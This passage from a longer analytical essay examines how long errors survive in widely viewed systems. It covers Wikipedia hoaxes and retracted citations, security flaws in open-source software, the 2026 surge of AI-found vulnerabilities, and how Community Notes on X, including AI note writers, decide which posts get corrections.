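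All thirteen false changes were found, but this is not conclusive because the discoveries may not have been independent. An editor who notices one false change can look up everything else the same person has edited, so finding the most obvious of the thirteen could have been enough to expose the others.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to avoid this in a later test, reported in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). In late 2007, he inserted small false statements into articles on philosophers, in ways meant to hide the connection between them, and checked after 48 hours whether editors had corrected them. His *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists 36 of these statements. Editors removed 15 within the 48 hours and marked three more as doubtful or in need of a source. The other 18 were still there, unmarked.

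A removal rate of one half is much worse than Halavais found, and even that may be too favourable. One editor removed the fibs about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green within minutes of each other, and another removed three in a row from the articles on Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas. Each editor seems to have found one fib and followed a trail from it to the other two. Without that trail, some of the six might have lasted much longer.

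The fibs were harder to catch than typical vandalism. Half of them lasted more than 48 hours, compared with four of the 25 cases (16%) in Cobb's sample. Both samples are small, but a difference in this direction is expected, since most of Cobb's cases were what he called adolescent fooling around.

Prominent articles had only limited protection against lasting fibs. Anderson (2008) reports in *48 Hours on Wikipedia* that corrections took about twice as long on less prominent articles, but this counts only the fibs that somebody corrected. Fibs about several of the most famous philosophers were still uncorrected after two days, though many people must have read the articles in that time. These fibs claimed that Kant wrote much-admired poetry, that Descartes was briefly a Freemason, and that Nietzsche wrote a letter in which he considered burning unsold books for the insurance money. The fib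 about Green, a far more obscure figure, lasted only five hours because an editor was working through a series of edits.

Detection can depend heavily on luck. A false claim that David Hume had taken up wrestling was questioned after more obvious vandalism drew an editor to the article. The claim had passed the 48-hour mark untouched when, about four hours later, a vandal added sexually explicit nonsense to the same page. An editor removed the nonsense immediately and, two minutes later, marked the wrestling claim as needing a source.

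Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found the results surprisingly similar, although Wikipedia and its community had changed a great deal. This makes it harder to dismiss the older figures as a product of Wikipedia's early years, at least for small, plausible falsehoods.

### Some topics attract more errors

The number of people misled on a page depends on how often errors appear as well as how long each one lasts. In October 2006, the article "Wiki" had about 3.1 million views, and 330,000 of them, more than 10%, were of a damaged version, compared with 0.67% for Wikipedia as a whole. Priedhorsky and colleagues found that editors repaired most of the damage to "Wiki" within minutes or hours, but vandals kept coming back.

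Hoaxers also seem to follow public attention. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, studied 83 hoax articles, comparing each with the genuine articles that people created on the same day. A new article has no earlier traffic of its own, so they used the traffic of the pages it linked to as a measure of interest in its topic. For each article they calculated

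(B − A)/(B + A)

where B is the median daily traffic to the linked pages in the week before the article appeared, and A is the median in the week after. A positive value means that interest was higher beforehand.

The value was higher for the hoax than for the average genuine article in 75 of the 83 cases. The average difference was 0.123, which means that if interest in the genuine articles' topics stayed level, interest in the hoaxes' topics would have been about 28% higher in the week before than in the week after. This fits the idea that attention to a topic encourages people to invent things about it, but the comparison can't prove that attention caused the hoaxes.

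The hoaxes came from a public list that includes only those that went undetected for more than a month or made the news, so they may not be typical. Links are also a crude guide to an article's topic, since many lead to general pages such as countries and years. A hoax on a popular topic can also get only a few views a day, for example if it's about a minor figure in a famous war.

Vandalism and hoaxes may not arrive at the same rate on every page. The example site in the previous section, where each page gained one error every ten years, therefore probably overstates how much of this damage is on quiet pages. Cobb found no vandalism in the histories of 75 of his 100 random articles, and most random Wikipedia articles have few readers. There is less reason to expect honest mistakes and outdated facts to cluster on popular topics, because they don't depend on a vandal who wants an audience.

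### Errors missing from the records

Kumar and colleagues report that 1% of the hoaxes that somebody eventually caught, or about 210 articles, had lasted more than a year. If another 200 hoaxes had already lasted that long without anyone noticing, the true share would be nearly 2%.

A number like 200 is plausible. Elebiary and Ciampaglia mention an editor on the Chinese Wikipedia who wrote 206 fake entries about medieval Russian history between 2019 and 2022. Kumar and colleagues ran their hoax-detecting program over English Wikipedia's history and found hoaxes that editors had missed. Undiscovered hoaxes have little effect on the median, but they could easily double the share that lasts for years.

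False statements inside genuine articles are even harder to count. Editors label hoax articles but have no label for a single invented claim in an otherwise accurate article, so Kumar and colleagues left these statements out of their study. The planted fibs suggest that such statements last longer than hoax articles. Half of the fibs went two days without a correction or a warning, while only 8% of the hoax articles went a day after patrol without being flagged.

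Most of these measurements are also old. The view counts for damaged pages end in 2006, before new-page patrol began, and the ClueBot NG outages were in 2011. Newer studies have measured other things. The Signpost (2025) describes one that used AI to help check a random sample of facts and estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts on English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. This doesn't show how long the errors have been there unless someone also traces their history. For citations to retracted papers, Retraction Watch reports correction times by academic field, with a median of 228 days in the physical sciences and much longer in the life and health sciences. Neither set of figures is broken down by traffic, so they don't show whether popular pages now lose their subtle errors any faster than they did when Kumar and colleagues found such a weak relationship.

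## Errors that many people see and few recognise

Researchers can use retractions to measure how long an error lasts when hardly any reader can recognise it. When a journal retracts a paper, withdrawing it from the scientific record, it publishes a dated notice. Researchers therefore know when a Wikipedia citation to that paper became a problem, and they can search the page's history for the edit that dealt with it.

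*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, the study that Retraction Watch described, covers 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers on 900 pages of English Wikipedia. In 28.4% of cases, the editor who added the citation mentioned the retraction in the text. The other 845 citations (71.6%) needed repair. Editors had added 608 of them before the retraction and 237 afterwards without a warning. The researchers suspect that some editors cited retracted papers because they worked from a saved copy or took the reference from another publication, and so never saw the notice on the publisher's website.

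The researchers counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the article's main text, since few readers check the reference list. They measured the time from the retraction, or from when the citation appeared if that was later. They excluded 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction and followed the remaining 762. The median time to correction was 3.68 years. In October 2024, 278 were still uncorrected, and one had lasted more than sixteen years. By comparison, editors flagged 92% of hoax articles within a day of patrol.

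Few viewers can have helped correct these citations. Pages with unmarked citations received 250 million views, and editors corrected 484 citations, or about one for every 500,000 views. The damage that Priedhorsky and colleagues measured, most of it obvious, was repaired about once for every 90 views. The comparison is rough, partly because the 250 million may include views from before a retraction. But even if only one viewer in a hundred read the sentence with the citation, there was only one correction for every 5,000 readers.

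Having specialists did not guarantee quick corrections either. Wikipedia has an organised group of volunteers for medical articles, yet the median correction time for health papers was 1,846 days, compared with 228 in the physical sciences and 724 in the social sciences. Only the life sciences were slower, at 2,720 days. Wikipedia also cites an unusually large share of retracted health papers, 2.2% compared with 0.64% of other health papers. The researchers suggest that checking old sources for new retractions may be more work than volunteers can do by hand.

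### What speeds up a correction

The researchers used a survival regression to find out which citations editors corrected sooner. This statistical model relates the correction rate to several features at once. It includes citations that nobody had corrected by treating each one as having lasted at least until the study ended. The model produces a hazard ratio for each feature. A ratio of 2 means that editors corrected citations with that feature at twice the rate of otherwise similar citations, and a ratio below 1 means that they corrected them more slowly.

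| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A bot has flagged the citation | 2.34 | 1.91 to 2.86 |
| The paper is free to read | 1.68 | 1.11 to 2.55 |
| The article presented the paper as disputed from the start | 1.63 | 1.03 to 2.60 |
| More posts about the paper on Twitter/X* | 1.62 | 1.35 to 1.94 |
| The page belongs to more Wikipedia categories* | 1.27 | 1.11 to 1.45 |
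| More people have edited the page* | 1.05 | 0.92 to 1.21 |
| More academic papers cite the paper* | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.97 |

\* For an increase of one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale.

The number of editors had no detectable effect. The confidence interval is consistent with a small benefit but makes a large one unlikely. At the top of the interval, an increase of one standard deviation, which probably means several times as many editors, raises the correction rate by only 21%. The model did not include page views, so it doesn't test the effect of traffic directly. But people who have edited a page are more likely to fix it than people who have only read it, so if more editors made so little difference, more readers probably wouldn't have made much either.

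RetractionBot, a program that adds a notice to the reference list when a paper cited on the page has been retracted, has the largest ratio. Comparing flagged citations with unflagged ones would have understated the bot's effect, because a citation has to last long enough for the bot to reach it. The researchers avoided this by counting each citation as unflagged until the day it was flagged. The bot identifies the retracted paper, so an editor who sees the notice only has to decide what to do about it. It doesn't bring the page any more readers.

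Public attention to the paper also seems to help, though less as time passes. The ratio for posts on Twitter/X falls from 1.62 to about 1.3 after 1,000 days. The low ratio for highly cited papers may mean that editors hesitate to challenge a source many scientists have relied on. These are correlations, and papers that attract many posts may differ from others in ways the model leaves out.

Some of the uncorrected citations may do little harm, because only about half of the papers in the regression had been retracted for fraud or serious error. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism or authorship disputes, and the findings of those papers may well be true. But editors were at first no faster to correct citations to fraudulent or mistaken papers than to the others. The difference emerged later, reaching a ratio of about 1.5 after 1,000 days.

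### Security flaws in widely used software

Anyone can read the code of open-source software, and volunteers maintain much of it. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that if a project has enough testers and developers, somebody will quickly understand almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it. He shortened this to "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

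The argument is most convincing for bugs that get in users' way, such as those that cause crashes. A security flaw usually has no effect in ordinary use, so millions of people can run a program every day without noticing it. To find the flaw, someone has to read or test the code with security in mind. The number of people who use a program is therefore weak evidence of how many check it.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long more than 5,000 flaws stayed in the code of 11 popular open-source projects before developers fixed them. They knew when developers had introduced 1,171 of the flaws, and used these to check a method for estimating the lifetimes of the rest. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, and the median was 1,078 days, about three years.

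The lifetimes of flaws varied greatly by project. The mean was 758 days for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, 1,733 for the Linux kernel, and 2,602 for OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of web traffic. OpenSSL's heavy use evidently did not lead people to find its flaws quickly.

The lifetimes roughly fit an exponential distribution, so the correction rate stayed about constant as flaws aged, unlike the rate for hoaxes. One reason may be that developers catch their crudest mistakes before anyone records them as security flaws. The data leave out flaws nobody had found, so the true lifetimes could be longer.

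Other measurements range from more than a year to about five years. Half of the flaws studied in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* went unfixed for over a year. *Is open source security a myth* cites a median of at least 2.6 years for flaws in the oldest code of OpenBSD, an operating system. Jon Corbet's 2010 analysis of the Linux kernel gave an average of about five years, according to the developer Kees Cook in *Security bug lifetime* (2016).

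The slow search does achieve something, but the evidence on trends is mixed. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, examined 22 years of flaws in OpenBSD and nine years in Firefox, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. Alexopoulos and colleagues, however, found that the average age of the flaws developers fixed was rising by about 43 days a year. The distribution of ages stayed exponential, but it should have changed shape if the hopeful explanation were right and developers were clearing old flaws faster than they added new ones.

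In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL for more than two years and affected an estimated 24% to 55% of the most visited secure websites. OpenSSL then had four core developers, all volunteers. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quotes Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, defending Raymond's saying on the grounds that in such cases "the eyeballs weren't really looking". He may well be right, but this defence makes the saying almost impossible to disprove, since anyone can explain a long-lived flaw by supposing that too few people looked. A project would need to know how many people are checking its code before it could rely on the saying.

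### Do more contributors mean fewer flaws?

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested the saying on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 by checking whether the number of developers who had changed a file was related to the security flaws later found in it. Meneely (2011), in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, extended the work to the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark.

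In all three projects, files with flaws tended to have had more developers than other files, the opposite of what we would expect if more developers made code safer. In the kernel, an average of five developers had changed each flawed file, compared with 2.2 for the other files. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% had a known flaw, compared with 2.9% of the rest. However, fewer than a tenth of the flawed files had that many developers.

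The flawed files in the kernel had also gone through far more changes (14.2 on average, against 4.0), and each change is another chance to make a mistake, so the finding doesn't show that extra developers cause flaws. It doesn't disprove Raymond's claim either, because the study could count only known flaws. If more people check the busiest files, they should find more of the flaws there, while similar flaws in less busy files go unnoticed.

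The results do show that a long list of contributors is no evidence that a file is safe. They can also help an auditor decide where to look. Meneely built a model from four measures of developer activity and tested it on files not used to train it. On average, the model flagged 7.7% of the files, and these included 40% of the flawed ones. An auditor choosing the same number of files at random would have found only 7.7% of the flawed files.

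### Important software that gets slow repairs

Heavy use doesn't guarantee that an error will be repaired quickly, even after someone recognises and reports it. In *Underproduction*, Champion and Hill (2021) studied 21,902 packages in Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers assemble from thousands of separate programs. They call a package underproduced if its quality is low compared with its importance.

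They measured importance by how many of about 200,000 computers had the package installed, and quality by how quickly its maintainers resolved bug reports, allowing for the severity of the bugs. They then ranked the packages on each measure, from 1 for the least installed or slowest to 21,902 for the most installed or fastest. The underproduction score is

log(importance rank / quality rank)

using the natural logarithm. A package with the same rank on both measures scores zero. One that ranks 20,000th for importance but 2,000th for quality scores log(10), or about 2.3.

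At least 4,327 packages, a fifth of the total, were underproduced. The count includes only packages whose score was clearly above zero. Most packages had ten or fewer bug reports, too few for a precise estimate, so the true number may be higher. Because the method compares packages with one another, it can't show whether Debian as a whole is neglected. The installation figures came from users who volunteered to share them and may not represent all users.

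Many of the worst cases were ordinary desktop tools, such as the program that manages power settings in the GNOME desktop. Users had reported the bugs in these tools. Because the score starts from a bug report, it can reveal neglected repairs but not flaws that nobody has noticed. Champion and Hill mention that OpenSSL had fewer reported bugs before Heartbleed than after it. Anyone who judged the library by its bug count would have thought it was in better shape just before the discovery.

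Adding people may not solve the problem. A follow-up study, *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (Champion and Hill, 2024), found that each additional person who had uploaded versions of a package was associated with 19.7% higher odds of underproduction. This could be because troubled packages attract more helpers. Team-maintained packages did no better than others once the model adjusted for other differences. The people working on bugs in underproduced packages also tended to be the best-connected members of the community, who may already have had too much to do.

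The idea of underproduction comes from research on Wikipedia. *Production Misalignment* (Champion, 2019) cites earlier work which found that more than 40% of English Wikipedia views went to articles of relatively low quality, although popular articles were better on average. Champion's own analysis of about 5.2 million edits found that as editors gained experience, they became less likely to work on articles whose quality lagged behind their popularity, though this trend levelled off. Volunteers choose what interests them, and the most experienced editors don't necessarily choose the pages where readers most need their help.

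### What AI searches found in 2026

In 2026, people began using AI systems to search large amounts of code for security flaws, which gave a rough test of how much the earlier, mostly human search had missed. Publicly known flaws get an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one tracking site had counted 97,664 new entries by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck had already counted more than 100,000. Its researcher Josh Bressers attributes most of the new entries to searches with AI.

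Most of these flaws were probably not new. If they are as old as those Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, about nine in ten were already in the code when the year began. This estimate is rough because their sample came from 11 open-source projects, while the catalogue also covers commercial products and newly written code. Some of the increase may come from new mistakes, or from people recording flaws they would once have fixed without an entry. Even so, tens of thousands of the flaws had probably existed unnoticed before that year.

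The total is a minimum, since nobody knows how many flaws remain. According to Google's figures, new disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). If the searchers had been running out of flaws, the monthly number should eventually have fallen.

Finding flaws faster does not mean that maintainers can fix them faster. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found, many of them through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to secure their software. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers were therefore marked as fixed.

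The share of reported flaws recorded as fixed should rise as maintainers work through the reports, and some may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. A fairer measure would be the share still unfixed 30 or 90 days after the report. Still, the backlog is unsurprising, because a fifth of Debian's packages were already being repaired slowly relative to their importance in 2020, long before AI systems were sending maintainers thousands of reports.

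The catalogue may also lag behind. Cornelißen cites VulnCheck's count of 442 entries credited to Anthropic by 9 November, far fewer than the roughly 5,000 flaws in the ledger. One entry can cover several flaws, and developers often wait for a fix before publishing an entry. The catalogue still leaves out many known flaws.

### How many of these flaws matter?

One might reply that most of these flaws are minor and will never be exploited. VulnCheck's figures partly support this, since the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. If the other 98.6% never hurt anyone, it may have been reasonable for volunteers to use their time on other work, even though many flaws went undiscovered for years.

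But if the share of flaws that are exploited holds steady while the total grows, the number of exploited flaws grows too. At 1.4%, the 48,150 entries for 2025 would include about 670 exploited flaws, and 100,000 entries would include about 1,400. Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, which is about two thirds more per month. Neither count includes exploitation that nobody detected.

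It is also hard to predict which flaws will matter. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams prioritise flaws by evidence of exploitation, by which of their systems are exposed and by the likely damage to the business, because severity scores alone are not enough. Teams can do this only for flaws they know about, and the low share of exploited flaws among those doesn't show that undiscovered ones are equally harmless.

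## Crowd fact-checking on X: which posts get a correction

Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system on X, shows a correction under a post only after other volunteers have rated it and people who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful. This is stricter than the process for software, where a maintainer can fix a flaw after one convincing report, or for Wikipedia, where an editor can correct a page without asking anyone. Most corrections written for Community Notes are never shown. Researchers can see where they fail because X releases the notes, the ratings and the scoring code.

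### How a note gets published

Contributors are volunteers who have had an X account for at least six months and have a verified phone number. Their notes explain why a post is misleading, usually with links to sources. New contributors start by rating other people's notes, and they can write their own once their ratings have matched the final outcome often enough. They then choose which posts to write about.

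Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note needs at least five ratings before X considers publishing it, and X locks the note's status after two weeks, as Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*. A published note appears directly under the post, which stays online.

A simple majority isn't enough. X fits a model that predicts how each rater will rate each note:

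predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, with helpful counting as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The rater term, iᵤ, is higher for people who give generous ratings. The note term, iₙ, is higher for notes that all kinds of raters like. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, fₙ. When the two have the same sign, the rater probably likes the note more than other people do. The model estimates viewpoints purely from patterns in past ratings, and X doesn't enter anyone's politics into it.

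The note term is the support that remains after the model has accounted for viewpoints. In an invented example, μ is 0.3, the rater terms are zero, and every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. A note with a note term of 0.10 and a viewpoint of 0.40 has a predicted rating of 0.8 from one side and 0 from the other. A second note, with a note term of 0.45 and a viewpoint of 0.05, has predicted ratings of 0.8 and 0.7. If nine in ten raters are on the first side, the first note averages 0.72, so a plain average would make it look popular.

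Wojcik and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, published notes with a note term above 0.40, so only the second note would have passed. X has since changed its rules, and a high note term is no longer the only test. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) found that the August 2026 code has two separate rules for publishing a note, both of which exclude notes that defend a post as accurate. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a further filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, even if most raters liked them.

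### Which posts contributors choose

Contributors choose which posts to write notes on, and a small group of them writes most of the notes. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the most active 10% of contributors had written 58% of about 1.8 million notes, and the top 1% had written 28%. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, one account that looks automated had written more than 33,000 notes by January 2025, mainly to warn about cryptocurrency scams and impersonators. A type of error that interests none of the most active contributors is likely to get few notes.

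In July 2024, X began letting ordinary users request a note on a post. Once a post had five requests, X alerted its top writers, who could decide whether to write one. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.9 million requests for 2.4 million posts. Only 6.3% of these posts reached the five requests needed for an alert. A threshold like this favours posts with many viewers, which writers are also most likely to find without help.

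Of the 98,685 eligible posts in English that the researchers could retrieve, 53.6% had at least one note, published or not. Requests seem to have prompted the notes on only a minority of these posts. The median time from a post to its first note was 8.2 hours, compared with 13.4 hours to its fifth request. Chuai and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the requested posts got a note because of an alert, counting posts where a top writer wrote one after the fifth request. Some of those writers might have found the post anyway.

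Contributors added notes to posts that were, on average, only slightly more misleading than posts without notes. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score how misleading each post was, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.405 for posts with a note and 0.389 for posts without one. Errors in the scores, which matched human judgements on 80% of a test sample, may hide some of the true difference. After adjustment for other features, posts with images or video had 23% higher odds of getting a note, while political posts had 29% lower odds.

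The alerts changed what top writers worked on. Among posts where only top writers had written notes, the notes on political posts had 29% higher odds of coming after the alert. Notes on the most misleading posts had 63% higher odds of coming after the alert than notes on posts that weren't misleading at all. Requests can therefore direct effort towards posts that writers would otherwise neglect, but so far they have done so only on a small scale.

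### Coverage rises with popularity, then levels off

Nearly all research on Community Notes starts with posts for which someone proposed or requested a note, so it leaves out false posts that nobody picked. Mohammadi and colleagues report that 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever had one published. That figure doesn't measure the share of all misleading posts that X corrects, which must be lower.

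Wack and Warren partly avoid this problem by starting with posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Their sample has 29,294 posts from queries in January and February 2026. Contributors wrote a note on 15.6% of them, and 3.3% had a published note. The researchers couldn't get view counts, so they divided the posts into fifths by number of likes.

| Fifth of posts, by likes | Median likes | Any note | Published note |
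|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 161 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Second | 1,400 | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Third | 4,394 | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| Fourth | 11,151 | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Highest | 36,039 | 34.4% | 6.2% |

Many of these posts needed no correction. Of those that Grok clearly judged true or false, it judged about half true. That share was similar in every fifth, from 55% in the lowest to 49% in the highest, so it can't explain why popular posts get so many more notes.

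Almost nobody writes notes on the least popular posts. More than a third of the most popular posts get a note, but only 18% of those have one published, compared with 27% of noted posts in the middle fifth by popularity. Rating is therefore a larger obstacle for the posts with the biggest audiences, perhaps because they are more divisive.

The typical post in the highest fifth has about eight times as many likes as one in the middle fifth, but posts in the highest fifth are only 1.6 times as likely to have a published note. If likes are a fair guide to views, uncorrected views must accumulate on popular posts, as they did on Wikipedia hoaxes that survived their first week. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers counted likes in August 2026, when published notes may already have reduced them on some posts.

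Even in the lowest fifth, half of the posts had more than 161 likes, and at least one person had asked Grok about each post. The sample therefore leaves out posts that hardly anyone saw and false claims that nobody thought to question. Only a random sample of posts could reveal these.

### Most notes never get a verdict

Most notes are never published. In the first four years, X published 8.3% of them. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that 17% of notes in English had no ratings and that more than 90% of all notes remained unpublished. Health notes do little better. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13% of 48,295 health notes had reached a verdict, with about 10% rated helpful.

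X labels undecided notes "Needs More Ratings" whether they have too few ratings or have plenty, mostly from people with similar viewpoints. More ratings from the same people won't help the second group. A post by Donald Trump with his police mugshot attracted 90 notes, the most of any post in Mohammadi and colleagues' data, and X published none of them.

Posts with more notes tend to get more ratings per note. The curve that Mohammadi and colleagues fitted to their data implies about 46 ratings for a post with one note and about 2,500 for a post with ten, or 250 per note. They suggest that ratings may be spread too thinly when several notes compete on one post, but these figures make that unlikely as a general explanation. When a post with many notes still has none published, disagreement is a more likely cause than a lack of ratings.

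For most other posts, attention probably does help. Contributors can say that a post needs no note, for example because it is only an opinion. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 13.9% of posts with such an objection had a published note, compared with 4.9% of other posts, although they had expected notes on these posts to be rare. This is probably because posts that get more attention attract more raters, which makes both an objection and enough support to publish a note more likely.

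### Hard claims get fewer ratings

In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) tested whether contributors neglect claims that take effort to check. They collected posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025 that had a proposed note calling them misleading. After they removed posts that had disappeared or made no relevant claim, 2,250 remained. Only 155 of these (6.9%) had a published note.

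The researchers then showed the posts, without any notes, to 382 adults in the United States. Two people rated each post from 1 to 5 for how believable the claim was and how difficult it would be to fact-check. A post had a 9.3% chance of having a published note when a person rated its claim as very easy to check, compared with 5.0% when a person rated it as very difficult.

The researchers also averaged the ratings for each post. By this measure, 10.5% of the posts with easy claims had a published note, compared with 4.6% of those with claims both hard to check and plausible. These hard, plausible claims made up 22% of the sample and are probably the most likely to mislead people. However, the 4.6% represents only about 23 of 496 posts.

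Contributors wrote as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but fewer people rated the notes on hard claims. For each step up the difficulty scale, the top note on a post had about 6.5 fewer ratings, compared with an average of 69. Most of the drop was in "helpful" ratings. "Not helpful" ratings also fell slightly, though they should have risen if hard claims had simply caused more disagreement. The analysis of ratings leaves out posts whose notes had no ratings, so it may understate the shortfall.

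The study's main weakness is that the people in the survey hardly agreed with each other. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance, was 0.075 for difficulty and 0.102 for believability. Wack and colleagues argue that random noise like this usually hides a real relationship instead of creating one. The result was indeed stronger when they averaged the two ratings: each step up in difficulty was associated with 25% lower odds of a published note, instead of 19%.

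They are right about random noise, but such low agreement also makes it hard to know what the scale measures. If two strangers can't agree on which vaccine claims are hard to check, their ratings may be a poor guide to what experienced contributors find hard.

The researchers checked several other explanations:

- **Popularity.** The result held after they adjusted for likes, reposts and the author's followers.
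- **Poorer notes.** Notes on hard claims had slightly fewer links (3.5 on average, against 4.0 for easy claims), and raters more often said that they missed key points. Raters were no more likely to call them incorrect or biased. Quality may explain part of the gap.
- **True claims.** Raters might hold back because the hard claims are true. An AI fact-checker with access to web search judged 72% of all the posts false and 17% true, and it was not significantly more likely to judge the harder ones true. It also took longer over them, which suggests that they really were harder to check.

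The evidence that hard claims get fewer ratings is reasonably good, but the evidence that laziness is the cause is weaker. Nobody observed how much effort raters made or why they skipped a note. Some may have realised that they couldn't judge a claim about immunology and sensibly left it to others. Rewards for rating difficult notes could help if raters are avoiding the effort, but if they lack the knowledge, X would need to send those notes to specialists.

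### How late the corrections come

Notes that X publishes often appear after most of a post's viewers have already seen it. The measured delay depends on when researchers start counting and which notes they include.

| Sample | What the researchers timed | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from January 2023 to May 2025 (Razuvayevskaya and colleagues) | From the post to its first helpful note | 15.3 hours |
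| The same notes | From writing a note to its helpful status | 6.2 hours |
| Human notes, September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street Institute) | From writing a note to its first verdict | 6.3 hours |
| English posts with at least five requests (Chuai and colleagues) | From the post to its first note, published or not | 8.2 hours |
| Posts that users asked Grok about (Wack and Warren) | From the first question to the first published note | 7.3 hours |

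Writing a note seems to take at least as long as rating it, although medians from different samples don't add up exactly. A few very slow cases make the averages much longer than the medians. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found an average of 65.7 hours from the post to its first helpful note.

These figures also leave out every note that never got a verdict. X never publishes most notes, so the median wait across all notes is infinite. Notes that are published tend to appear early. In the vaccine study, 139 of the 155 posts with a published note had it within a day. The chance of a correction evidently falls as a post ages, much as it does for Wikipedia hoaxes.

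Mohammadi and colleagues cite work showing that a post typically reaches 80% of its audience within 15 hours. They also cite a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading posts drew a reply disputing them within two hours, while notes took about 24 hours on average. Somebody usually recognises the error quickly, so much of the delay comes from turning that objection into a note that others will approve.

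### AI note writers and the supply of raters

Since September 2025, approved AI accounts have written notes alongside people. By March 2026, 24 of these accounts had written 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total for the period, according to R Street Institute. X published 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

The comparison slightly favours the AI accounts, which can only write notes that call a post misleading. About 18% of human notes defend the post, and X never publishes those. Without them, the publication rate for human notes would be about 11%, still well below the AI accounts' 18%. The AI accounts also choose which posts to write notes on, so they may be choosing easier cases.

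AI can greatly shorten the time it takes to write a note. Fu and colleagues' system for health posts drafts one in under two minutes on average. But people still have to rate the notes, and AI notes waited a median of 6.0 hours for a verdict, about as long as human notes.

When notes are better, X can publish more of them from the same number of ratings. Raters gave about 304 ratings for every AI note that X published and about 908 for every human note it published, including ratings of notes that weren't published. At those rates, a million ratings would yield about 3,300 published AI notes or 1,100 human ones.

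Unless raters do more work, each additional note either waits in the queue or takes ratings away from another. R Street Institute counted 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings and estimated that X would have published about 6,200 of them if enough people had rated them. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that these notes were as good as those that reached a verdict. Raters may have skipped some because they saw no need for them. When raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, about half the time they said that the post didn't need a note.

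Disagreement among raters seems to block more AI notes than a lack of ratings does, based on figures from R Street Institute, although the institute calls rater attention the binding constraint. About 22,500 AI notes had no verdict because they officially needed more ratings. If 7,040 of those lacked ratings, the filter that blocks notes with one-sided support had held back the other two thirds. Hiring or rewarding more raters would do little for these notes unless the new raters had different viewpoints from the existing ones.

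So far, the extra notes haven't slowed verdicts down. The median wait for a verdict fell from 7.5 hours to about 5 over the seven months, even as the AI share of new notes rose to 12.7%. A backlog could still be growing, because the median leaves out notes that never get a verdict.

Software can read every post, so AI note writers could in principle cover the unpopular posts that people ignore. R Street Institute could not tell whether they do, because the notes data don't include likes or views. Even if they do, those notes still need enough raters to visit them.

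### Comparison with professional fact-checkers

Meta is also testing community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Indicator, a publication about online deception, looked for notes on posts that professional fact-checkers had checked. It found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts.

These figures would be a fair estimate of how many false posts get notes only if volunteers and professionals chose posts independently, which they probably don't. Both groups may prefer claims that are in the news, which would inflate the overlap. But Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which contributors favoured posts from influential users while professionals more often checked smaller accounts, which would reduce it. Professionals may therefore cover some of the posts that volunteers miss, although they can check far fewer.

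Professional fact-checkers aren't clearly faster than note writers. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite average delays of up to four days for professional fact-checks, and their own average for a helpful note is 2.7 days. The two approaches also overlap, since the AI note writers often cite Reuters, Snopes and PolitiFact. If platforms stopped paying for professional fact-checking, notes might lose some of the evidence that makes them convincing.

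### What X gains from strict agreement

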